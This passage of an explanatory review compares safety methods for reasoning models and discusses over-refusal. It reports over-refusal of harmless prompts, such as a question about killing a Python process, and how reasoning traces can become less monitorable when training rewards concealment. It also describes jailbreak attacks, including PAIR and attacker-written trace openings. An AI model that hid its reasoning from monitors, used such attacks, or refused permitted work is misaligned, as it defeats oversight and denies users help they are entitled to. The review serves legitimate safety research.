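Defenders of deliberative alignment can also reply that training a model to imitate a trace that cites a policy puts a different pressure on it than penalizing a bad thought. SFT trains the model to reproduce particular texts, and the pressure stops once it does, whereas RL keeps rewarding anything that raises the score, including concealment. A developer can use SFT to teach policy-based reasoning and then reward only the answer, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

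The distinction is sound, but imitation can still do harm. Redwood Research, an independent safety organization, notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI sometimes trains models on outputs from earlier ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning. It adds that rewards for answers can also change the trace. One reader of the review suggested that SFT might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, wherever the examples come from. If so, training on a thousand exemplary traces from STAR-1 could make a model's reasoning look more principled than the process behind it.

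### Evidence from large models

Two laboratories have graded traces by mistake, which provides some evidence from models much larger than those in the safety papers. OpenAI discovered that graders had read the reasoning in part of the RL for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward during training of Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

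Redwood Research considers OpenAI's evidence moderately strong. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general monitorability score stayed fairly constant. But if a model mentioned harmful goals in one trace out of a thousand and the grader marked down only those traces, training could remove the mentions without changing the general score. The reviewers put the chance that training had suppressed such signs at roughly 3%. The affected graders handled only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, so the incident is weak evidence of what happens when a developer grades every trace, as RAPO does.

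Models can also become harder to monitor when graders never see the trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that RL with automatically checkable answers can make traces more informative early in training, but that this depends strongly on the training data. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that RL and model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain, and that some architecture changes and better base models let models do more without writing any reasoning. The researchers treat both abilities as imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. After testing models before release, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)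 that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

OpenAI has kept its policy and now scans its training runs for accidental grading of reasoning traces. It has also promised to report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models for as long as it relies on reading their traces. Many developers of open-weight models do not state how much training pressure they put on the traces.

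### Scoring steps without training on them

A runtime scorer such as SafeThink's can evaluate the same steps as a training judge without changing the model's weights. If the scorer rejects the list of weapon parts, the model writes a different step for this user but is just as likely to produce the list for the next one. The model also doesn't learn how to avoid rejection. The operator can keep a record of the rejected step, whereas a model trained against such steps may stop writing them down.

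Zhang and colleagues used STAIR's search results for both training and runtime control. They trained the main model on the results and used the step values to train a process reward model, which scores partial traces while the main model runs. Guiding a search over possible next steps with this reward model raised the trained Llama model's resistance to jailbreaks from 0.88 to 0.94.

Selecting steps or responses in this way also applies pressure, because it can favor a misleading trace that scores well, but the effect is limited. A response with probability p appears among N samples with probability at most N × p, so best-of-8 can make a misleading response at most eight times as likely. Training has no such limit, because its updates accumulate.

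The separation lasts only as long as developers keep the scorer's choices out of later training. In rejection sampling, which Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, developers fine-tune the model on its own best-of-N responses. If they fine-tune on traces that a runtime scorer has selected, they also train the model toward the kind of reasoning the scorer rates highly.

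## Combining the two approaches

Rejection sampling is one of several ways to turn runtime control into training data. Other methods use what training has done to a model to control it better at runtime. One reason to combine the approaches is that developers choose the training prompts, so they know which ones are harmful. They can therefore use interventions during training that would be much too blunt for real users, because a runtime safeguard rarely has advance information about whether a request is harmful.

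### ThinkSafe

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have a model write its own safety training data:

1. They take a set of prompts already labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Before each harmful prompt, they add "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
3. A frozen copy of the model writes a reasoning trace and an answer for every prompt. Harmless prompts get no added instruction.
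4. Llama Guard 3 checks the responses, and the researchers discard any that it classifies as unsafe.
5. They delete the added instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts and responses, using LoRA.

The researchers call the instruction "refusal steering", but it is ordinary text in the prompt and doesn't alter activations directly. As with the policy in deliberative alignment, deleting it makes the model learn to respond the same way without it. The instruction would be a bad runtime safeguard because it would also direct the model to refuse the question about killing a Python process.

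ThinkSafe assumes that the model can already explain why a request is harmful, even if it usually complies. The filter results support this, as Llama Guard discarded only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts and 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's. But the instruction tells the model that the prompt is harmful, so these figures show that the model can refuse convincingly, not that it can recognize harm unaided. With the 0.6B model, instructions to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent gave worse results than a direct instruction to refuse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkSafe may fail on a model with no safety training.

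### Why a model's own traces disturb it less

STAR-1 and similar methods train a model on traces from a stronger one. These traces may be excellent, but they also teach the student another model's vocabulary and habits, which can disrupt its own way of reasoning. Lee and colleagues measure this mismatch with KL divergence, the same quantity that SafeThink uses to choose a phrase. For a given prompt, the divergence of the training responses from the model's normal responses has two parts:

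D(training ‖ model) = −log a + D(training ‖ model's own safe responses)

Here *a* is the share of the model's normal responses that pass the safety filter. The first part does not depend on where the training responses come from, because any method that trains only on safe responses has to move the model away from its unsafe ones. The second part is the extra change, which is zero if the training responses match the safe ones the model would have written anyway.

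Suppose a model meets a harmful request with a short refusal 30% of the time, a long refusal 10% of the time and compliance 60% of the time. Then a is 0.4, and three quarters of its safe responses are short. The divergence depends on who writes the training refusals:

| Source of the refusals | Short | Long | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, without the instruction | 75% | 25% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
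| The model, told to refuse | 90% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| A stronger model | 25% | 75% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1.47 |

In the second row, the instruction makes refusals more common but may also change what they look like. The proof therefore guarantees the smallest possible change only for harmless prompts, where ThinkSafe adds no instruction. Overall, ThinkSafe has a lower divergence than a teacher only if the instruction distorts the responses less than the teacher would.

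Measurements on real models suggest the distortion is small. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a value of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's training data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1's.

The researchers also trained two models of similar size on each other's reasoning traces. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 percentage points of reasoning accuracy after training on traces from a 1.5B DeepSeek model. Some of this loss may have come from imitating a weaker reasoner, since the DeepSeek model scored about 11 points lower before training. But the DeepSeek model's reasoning also got worse after training on traces from Qwen, the better reasoner, so a mismatch between the models probably matters too.

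In one test, training Qwen3-8B on its own responses barely changed its safety when those responses were generated without the instruction. The frozen model answered each prompt five times, and the researchers kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability a, the prompt is kept with probability a⁵, which is 3% when a is 50% and 77% when a is 95%. The model therefore trained mostly on requests it already handled well. A less strict rule might have worked better, so the test probably exaggerates how much the instruction contributes.

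### ThinkSafe's results

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with STAR-1 and other training methods. These are results for two 8B models, with reasoning accuracy averaged over four tests of mathematics and science:

| Model | Training | Harmful responses (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 29.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
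| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 7.4% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | None | 49.7% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | STAR-1 | 17.6% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | ThinkSafe | 21.2% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe was much safer than STAR-1 and refused fewer harmless prompts. On the DeepSeek model, STAR-1 was safer but refused far more harmless prompts and reduced reasoning accuracy by about 3 points. The safety gap was larger on StrongReject's plain harmful requests, where the ThinkSafe model gave harmful responses 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% for STAR-1. A model may learn easily from its own traces, but those traces can't be much better than its judgment.

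Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged harm in the tests, which could have favoured ThinkSafe. Filtering with a different model, WildGuard, gave nearly the same results, so this was probably not a serious problem.

The comparison with RL used only Qwen3-0.6B. The safety average below combines harmful responses on three benchmarks with refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better:

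| Method | Safety average | Reasoning accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 hours |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 hours |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 hours |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 hours |

ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time, including data generation, but it reasoned slightly less well. It is faster because it generates the training responses once, whereas GRPO keeps sampling new ones as the model changes. The KL term recovered most of the lost reasoning ability by training the model to match the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token on harmless prompts. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes new responses throughout training, and a frozen copy that has the refusal instruction corrects them token by token.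 This method worked well but was the slowest.

This is a good result for ThinkSafe but a limited test of RL. The model was tiny, and the GRPO reward covered only Llama Guard's safety rating and correct formatting. It left out useful answers and good safety analysis, which RAPO and other methods reward.

### SafePath with and without training

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of adding the sentence "Let's think about safety first" to a model's reasoning, using models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the untrained form, software inserts the sentence at the start of every reasoning trace, as in Thinking Intervention. In the trained form, the model learns to write the sentence itself when a prompt is harmful. Training covers only the sentence's eight tokens, so the model never sees an example of a refusal. For the 8B model, it took a minute and a half, with 40 harmful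 prompts and 40 mathematics problems.

| Test | 7B: none | 7B: untrained | 7B: trained | 8B: none | 8B: untrained | 8B: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (harmfulness) | 49.2% | 14.8% | 10.4% | 37.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmfulness) | 41.4% | 22.1% | 12.7% | 36.2% | 20.7% | 7.7% |
| MATH-500 (accuracy) | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 90.4% | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| GPQA (accuracy) | 54.6% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 44.4% | 52.5% | 48.0% |

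Inserting the sentence without training gave 54% to 89% of the trained form's safety benefit, depending on the model and test. Training therefore improved safety further, whereas in the experiment with self-written guidelines, putting the guideline in the prompt worked better than training the model on it. The two forms had similar effects on reasoning. The 8B model lost 6 points on MATH-500 with training and 10 without, although the researchers describe SafePath as preserving reasoning ability.

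The trained form may have an advantage because the model can repeat the sentence later in the trace. The 8B model wrote it 0.22 times per response on MATH-500, 1.71 times on StrongReject and more than eight times under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. This resembles SafeThink, except that the model determines when the reminder appears. Repeating the sentence doesn't always work, since PAIR still succeeded against the trained 8B model 26.3% of the time, down from 95.0%.

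Jeung and colleagues also tested an attacker who can write in the reasoning trace, by starting it with "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user". Training reduced the 8B model's rate of harmful responses to this attack from 18.1% to 8.6%. They ran the jailbreak tests only on the trained form, so it is unclear how much of this robustness the inserted sentence would provide without training.

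The choice of sentence still matters when a model learns to write it. Training the 8B model to write "I think it's a harmful request" instead of "Let's think about safety first" lowered its BeaverTails score to 2.7%, but also lowered its MATH-500 accuracy to 47.6%. On a currency problem, the model wrote that the request was harmful and then refused to answer. "Let's think about safety first" does not commit the model to a verdict, so the model can go on to solve the problem.

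SafePath has been less successful in other tests. When Lee and colleagues trained the same 8B model with it, harmful responses on StrongReject fell only from 54.0% to 51.4%. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, training SafePath on ThinkSafe's larger set of prompts instead of the usual 400 lowered its safety average from 20.7% to 11.5% (lower is safer). ThinkSafe achieved 4.5%, which suggests that learning a whole safe trace is more useful than learning only its first sentence.

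### Training on flawed reasoning

Developers can also insert bad reasoning during training so that the model learns to recover from it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) introduces one such method, RECAP. For some of the model's attempts in RL, the software supplies the start of the reasoning trace and the model continues from there. This opening comes from a weakly aligned model that has started to help if the prompt is harmful, and is overcautious if the prompt is harmless.

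For the weapon request, the inserted opening might list the parts the user needs, and the model would have to identify the danger and refuse. For the Python question, the opening might raise ethical concerns about killing, and the model would have to recognize that a process is software and give the command. If the model follows the opening, it answers the weapon request and refuses the Python question.

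Training a model to recover from inserted flawed openings directly targets reasoning models' tendency to settle on an outcome early. Ordinary RL gives a model little practice at recovering, because a model that usually starts well seldom has to. The software stops inserting the openings once training ends, and the researchers report that the ability to recover carries over to ordinary prompts. Training on both kinds of flawed opening should also make the model less likely to refuse every time it changes course.

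### Choosing among a trained model's responses

Runtime methods can also build on safety training. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* presents inserted text as a complement to fine-tuning. *ARMOR* (2025) combines training and runtime control much as STAIR does. It samples several candidates for each reasoning step and scores them against known answers, for example on whether the model identified the user's real intent. It pairs the best candidates with the worst and uses the pairs for DPO and to train a process reward model, which chooses among candidate steps at runtime.

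*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* shows that a developer can choose among responses without training a scorer, by comparing the trained model with its earlier version. The researchers used seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters as teachers, and six ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as students. They trained a separate copy of each student on each teacher's policy-based reasoning, which produced 42 models.

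Larger teachers gave safer responses but did not reliably produce safer students. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 11.0% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts after learning from an 8B teacher, but with 47.3% after learning from a 70B one. Very small teachers harmed students' general ability more. The 14B student solved 84.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after learning from the 70B teacher, but only 44.2% after learning from the 1.5B teacher. These results fit the argument for ThinkSafe, since a teacher's own safety poorly predicts how well a particular student will learn from it.

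The trained student models were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had initially led to an unsafe response led to safe ones more than half the time. Sampling eight responses and choosing the best one (best-of-8) could therefore help, if there was a good way to identify the safe responses.

The researchers found that unsafe responses stayed closer to the internal state of the base model, meaning the student before it learned to reason about safety. To measure this, they run both versions on the same prompt and response, and take the hidden state at the last token from the same layer of each:

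similarity = (h_trained · h_base) / (|h_trained| |h_base|)

The software scores each response by the cosine similarity between the trained model's internal state and the base model's, and keeps the response with the lowest score. SafeCompass also uses cosine similarity. Suppose one response gives the states (3, 4) in the trained model and (4, 3) in the base model, for a similarity of 0.96, and another gives (0, 5) and (4, 3), for a similarity of 0.6. The software keeps the second because training has changed the model's internal state more for that response.

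The researchers interpret this as evidence that unsafe behaviour survives from the base model, but at least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Training taught the students to refuse, so their internal states should differ most from the base model's when they refuse. Low similarity to the base model could then indicate a refusal, whatever the origin of the unsafe responses.

The table shows how each way of choosing changed the results compared with taking a single response. All figures are relative changes, so a 30% reduction would take an ASR of 20% to 14%:

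| Choice among eight responses | DAN (ASR) | WildJailbreak (ASR) | StrongReject (ASR) | GSM8K (accuracy) | MMLU (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Largest KL divergence from base model | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Least similar to base model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
| Least similar, after further RL | −21.9% | −35.3% | −48.0% | −5.3% | −9.7% |

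Choosing the least similar response reduced the attack success rate by about a third, and the benefit persisted after RL with GRPO. The detailed RL results cover only 12 teacher-student pairs, with students of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Choosing the most confident response, which can help in mathematics, made the models much less safe. Choosing the least similar response did almost nothing for ordinary chat models compared with their own base versions, so its benefit seems to depend on the kind of training the students received.

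The method caused relative drops of 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though the researchers describe the loss of general ability as minimal. Some models lost much more. For the 14B student with the 8B teacher, the method lowered ASR on WildJailbreak from 9.8% to 3.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 57.0% to 42.2%. This is unsurprising, because there is no reason to expect the least familiar answer to a chemistry question to be correct. The researchers got better results by choosing the best layer for each model and benchmark, but they made that choice after seeing the scores and treat those results as an upper bound.

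An operator could avoid much of the loss by using the method only when a safety scorer flags a request. Using it on every request might also increase over-refusal, which the study did not measure. For example, if one of eight responses to the Python question is a refusal, it could easily be the least similar to the base model, and the user would then receive it.

The method also added little protection against an attacker who adapts. Under PAIR, deliberative alignment lowered the attack success rate against a 7B student from 68% to 18%, and adding best-of-8 left it at 18%. For the 1B Llama student, deliberative alignment lowered the rate from 88% to 68%, and adding best-of-8 lowered it only to 66%.

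## Safety and over-refusal measured side by side

Scale Labs, a research group at Scale AI, points out that most safety benchmarks count every refusal as a success, so they miss the harm of turning away people with good reasons to ask, such as security staff defending their own network. Developers who measure both safety and over-refusal usually choose their own prompts, judges and models, which makes their methods hard to compare. Ri and colleagues at Princeton avoided this problem by putting nine methods through the same test.

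### Nine methods on the same prompts

The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The runtime methods they tested were PSR, in which the model periodically checks its own text; SafeRemind, which inserts a reminder when entropy is low; and the untrained form of SafePath, which opens every trace with "Let's think about safety first". They also trained each model with STAR-1, SafeKey, ThinkSafe, RAPO, STAIR and R1-ACT. R1-ACT fine-tunes a model on 959 harmful requests, each paired with a short trace that labels the request harmful and then ends.

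The 2,500 harmful prompts were 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts from FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety. Ri and colleagues left out easier sets such as AdvBench, which leave little room for improvement. Even without a safeguard, three of the four models complied with AdvBench prompts less than 5% of the time. Most of the 2,885 harmless prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, two sets of requests that sound dangerous but aren't.

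Four guard models read each final answer and voted on whether it was a refusal. If three of the four voted yes, the answer counted as three quarters of a refusal. Using several judges makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one of them. The guards ignored the reasoning trace, and their votes concerned refusal, not harm. These are the results for three of the models, with ASR first and ORR second:

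| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| SafeRemind (runtime) | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| SafePath (runtime) | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| STAR-1 (training) | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey (training) | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| ThinkSafe (training) | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
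| RAPO (training) | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR (training) | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

No method lowered both error rates on any of the four models. Wherever the ASR fell, the ORR rose.

Three of the safety training methods made GPT-OSS-20B, initially the safest of the four models, much less safe. STAR-1 raised its ASR from 26.5% to 71.7%, SafeKey had almost the same effect, and R1-ACT raised it to 54.6%. Around a thousand examples seem to have undone much of the model's initial safety. All three methods train on traces that the model did not generate. ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own traces, lowered the ASR to 18.8%. This fits the argument that training on another model's traces disrupts what a model has already learned.

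With SafePath, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 68% of the harmful prompts and 72% of the harmless ones, which is slightly less accurate than refusing at random. This can happen because the harmful prompts disguise their purpose and the harmless ones sound alarming, so a model that reacts mainly to how alarming a prompt sounds will misjudge many of both.

### What a lower ASR costs

One way to compare the methods is to ask how many points of ASR each removed for every point of ORR it added:

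exchange rate = (ASR before − ASR after) / (ORR after − ORR before)

On Qwen3-8B, SafePath lowered ASR by 18.7 points and raised ORR by 7.5, or about 2.5 points of ASR reduction for each point of ORR added. ThinkSafe lowered ASR by 56.0 points and raised ORR by 38.6, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRemind | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
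| SafePath | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| STAR-1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | ASR rose |
| SafeKey | 1.4 | ASR rose | ASR rose |
| ThinkSafe | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| RAPO | 1.8 | ASR rose | ASR rose |
| STAIR | 0.8 | ASR rose | 0.0 |

The ranking changes from model to model. SafePath has the best rate on Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe on Phi-4-Reasoning, and SafeRemind, narrowly, on GPT-OSS-20B. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO leads at 1.8, followed by SafeRemind at 1.6, PSR at 1.5, SafePath at 1.4 and STAR-1 at 1.1. A developer who chose a method based on the Qwen results and applied it to Phi could easily make the model worse.

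Methods that reduce ASR only slightly also tend to have a better exchange rate. A slightly more cautious model first refuses the prompts that look worst, and most of those are harmful. To lower ASR further, it has to refuse more doubtful prompts, many of them harmless, so each additional point of ASR reduction brings more over-refusal. SafePath may have a better rate than ThinkSafe only because it reduced ASR less.

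Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, offers a way to check. Imagine that the model gives every prompt a suspicion score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals of both kinds, while a better model gives harmful and harmless prompts scores that lie further apart. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages is

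separation = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 50% of harmless ones has a separation of 1. So does a model that refuses 50% and 16%, which is equally good at telling the prompts apart but has a higher threshold. Applied to the study's figures, the formula gives:

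| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| SafePath | 0.63 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| STAR-1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| ThinkSafe | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| RAPO | 0.78 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

On Qwen3-8B, SafePath and ThinkSafe have the same separation. By this measure, the difference between the ratios of 2.5 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 reflects only how far each method pushed the model towards refusing. An operator who can tolerate few wrongful refusals would choose SafePath, and one who is more worried about jailbreaks would choose ThinkSafe.

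Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly change how readily models refuse, without improving the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. This fits the STAR-1 result on Qwen3-8B, where the ASR fell by more than half but the separation also fell. The conclusion seems to understate RAPO, which raised the separation from 0.43 to 0.78 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.26 to 0.93 on Olmo. ThinkSafe also raised the separation on all three models in the table, though only slightly. The separation measure assumes bell curves, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful.

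RAPO's bad results on Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B may partly come from how the researchers applied it. Its software is written for models that mark their reasoning the way Qwen3 does, so they had to adapt the procedure for these two models. They say the changes left the underlying method intact, but RAPO failed only on the models that needed them and did very well on the other two.

### How early the outcome becomes predictable

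Ri and colleagues argue that making a model think about safety can lead to more refusals instead of better ones because the reasoning has little to do with the decision. They support this with several experiments on the untreated models.

The first is a probe, a simple statistical model that reads the network's internal state. They had each model answer every prompt once and recorded whether it refused. They then took the hidden state in the last layer at the first token of the trace, compressed it to 100 numbers and fitted

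p(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the compressed state, w and b are the fitted values, and σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers tested the probe only on responses they had not used to fit it. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

A probe given only the first word predicted no better than chance on three models and slightly better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B. A possible explanation comes from *First Token Matters* (2026), which reports that the last layers of a reasoning model favour openings such as "Okay" and suppress words that would begin a refusal, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. Ri and colleagues also placed probes at 20 points along the prompt. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, just before the model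 began to reason.

Accurately predicting whether a model will refuse does not prove that it has already decided. Some kinds of prompt may nearly always lead to refusal, in which case a probe can predict the refusal just by detecting the kind of prompt.

The continuation test, which compares eight final responses sampled from the same partly written trace, gets closer to the decision. The researchers calculated how much the responses disagreed:

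disagreement = average of 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the eight responses that refuse. The score is 0 for eight refusals, 0.44 for seven and 1 for four. If each response independently refused with probability 0.5, the average score would be 0.875. The measured average was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace, and it kept falling.

This is strong evidence that the last four fifths of the trace rarely change the outcome. It is weaker evidence about the first fifth. In a 2,000-token trace, the first fifth is 400 tokens, which is more than enough to work out what a user wants. The test can't distinguish a model that decided before it started to write from one that decided in its second paragraph.

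In another experiment, the researchers turned reasoning off completely and compared 32 responses to each prompt with 32 produced after normal reasoning. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it made Qwen, Olmo and Phi comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, which reduced over-refusal but made them less safe. It had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS, which refused more of both. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past their natural stopping point changed little.

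Jeung and colleagues had seen part of this effect on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When they made the 7B model skip its reasoning, its harmfulness score on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to zero, compared with 14.8% when they inserted the SafePath sentence. They did not count refusals of harmless prompts, which may have increased as they did in the Princeton experiment.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* makes a wider comparison of 18 models in five families, and also found that reasoning did not improve the accuracy of refusals in four of the families. DeepSeek R1 was the exception. An experiment with distilled models traced its advantage to RL, since models that had only imitated reasoning traces did not have it. The accompanying paper, *When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026), describes a common type of trace in which the model assesses the request but treats the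 decision as straightforward. Models that reasoned this way made the right decision on 97% of harmless requests but only 61% of harmful ones.

### Sentences that change nothing

Reasoning traces often look as if the model is weighing a decision. It may start to plan an answer, note that the request could hurt someone, and then return to the plan. Ri and colleagues tested whether these changes of direction affect the final response. For each of 500 prompts, they took four traces and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Wherever a trace switched between refusal and compliance, the researchers cut it before and after the switch and sampled 100 final responses from each cut.

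Suppose a model plans to comply, then writes that the request looks dangerous. If it refuses 2 times out of 100 before that passage and 3 times after it, the passage has made no detectable difference. A rise from 30 to 80 would show that the passage made refusal more likely.

The models can apparently deliberate about safety, but seldom do. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained any swing. Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, and about three quarters occurred when the model was already at least 95% certain to refuse or to comply. The swings that did have an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

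These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning has no effect. All three labelling models gave the same label to only 64% of sentences, and a swing caused only by a wrong label will have no effect. With 100 responses on each side, the test also misses small shifts. Neither problem is likely to explain such a large majority.

The experiments suggest that inserted text causes over-refusal because a trace usually continues as it began, so a cautious opening leads to a cautious ending whether or not the request deserves it. The traces support this explanation, since SafePath reduced the number of swings by 40% to 82% and the other runtime methods usually reduced it too. These reductions came with more wrongful refusals, although fewer swings are not bad in themselves, because a model that correctly spots a weapon request at once has no reason to waver.

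Safety training with ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own traces, left the outcome as predictable from the first token as before and reduced the number of swings in the traces. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from other sources, made the outcome harder to predict from the first token and left the number of meaningful swings about the same. Neither approach consistently made the models deliberate more.

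*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes TARS, a method that may do better. It starts with light SFT on varied reasoning traces, then uses RL with separate rewards and a mix of harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts. The trained models reasoned for longer on ambiguous prompts, where deliberation should help most, and balanced safety and refusal better than models trained with SFT or DPO. The Princeton study did not include TARS among its nine methods, so the evidence for its advantage comes from its developers' own tests.

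### Why the original papers report better results

In their own tests on Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues found that ThinkSafe greatly improved safety while hardly affecting harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found a large increase in over-refusal on the same model:

| Training | Harmful responses (Lee, WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts refused (Lee, XSTest) | ASR (Ri) | ORR (Ri) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
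| None | 38.4% | 0.4% | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| STAR-1 | 29.3% | 6.8% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| SafeKey | 28.8% | 8.8% | 56.3% | 28.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.4% | 1.2% | 30.9% | 44.6% |

ThinkSafe reduced harmful responses by about 39 percentage points for each percentage point of over-refusal it added in Lee and colleagues' results, but by 1.5 in Ri and colleagues' results. The first ratio is fragile because it depends on only two additional refusals. Over-refusal rose from one to three of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (0.4% to 1.2%).

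The choice of harmless prompts explains part of the gap. Without any safeguard, GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 58.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. The same method can appear to cause very few wrongful refusals on XSTest and many on OR-Bench-Hard. Neither figure measures the share of ordinary users who would be wrongly refused, since few people write prompts like those in OR-Bench-Hard.

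The choice of judge matters even more for harmful prompts. Ri and colleagues measured an ASR of 85.7% for Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak alone, more than twice the 38.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for the same model. On StrongReject, the figures were 30.1% and 4.5%. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether the response was harmful, whereas the Princeton judges classified whether the model had refused. If a jailbreak wraps a weapon request in a story and the model writes a story with no usable information, Llama Guard should classify the response as safe, but the Princeton rule counts the attack as successful. ASRs from different studies therefore can't be compared, even for the same model and benchmark.

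Methods also change when other people apply them. Ri and colleagues trained ThinkSafe for one pass over the data instead of three, filtered the data with a different guard model and adapted more parts of the Qwen network. They trained STAR-1 with batches two to five times as large as in the original, which works out to roughly 8 to 20 weight updates instead of 40. These choices are reasonable for a large comparison, but a developer focused on one method would tune its settings.

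A striking case concerns the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Two groups trained or obtained versions of it with the same methods and tested them on XSTest's harmless prompts:

| Version of the 7B model | Refused, according to Lee and colleagues | Refused, according to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| STAR-1 | 2.4% | 36.4% |
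| SafePath (trained) | 0.0% | 41.2% |

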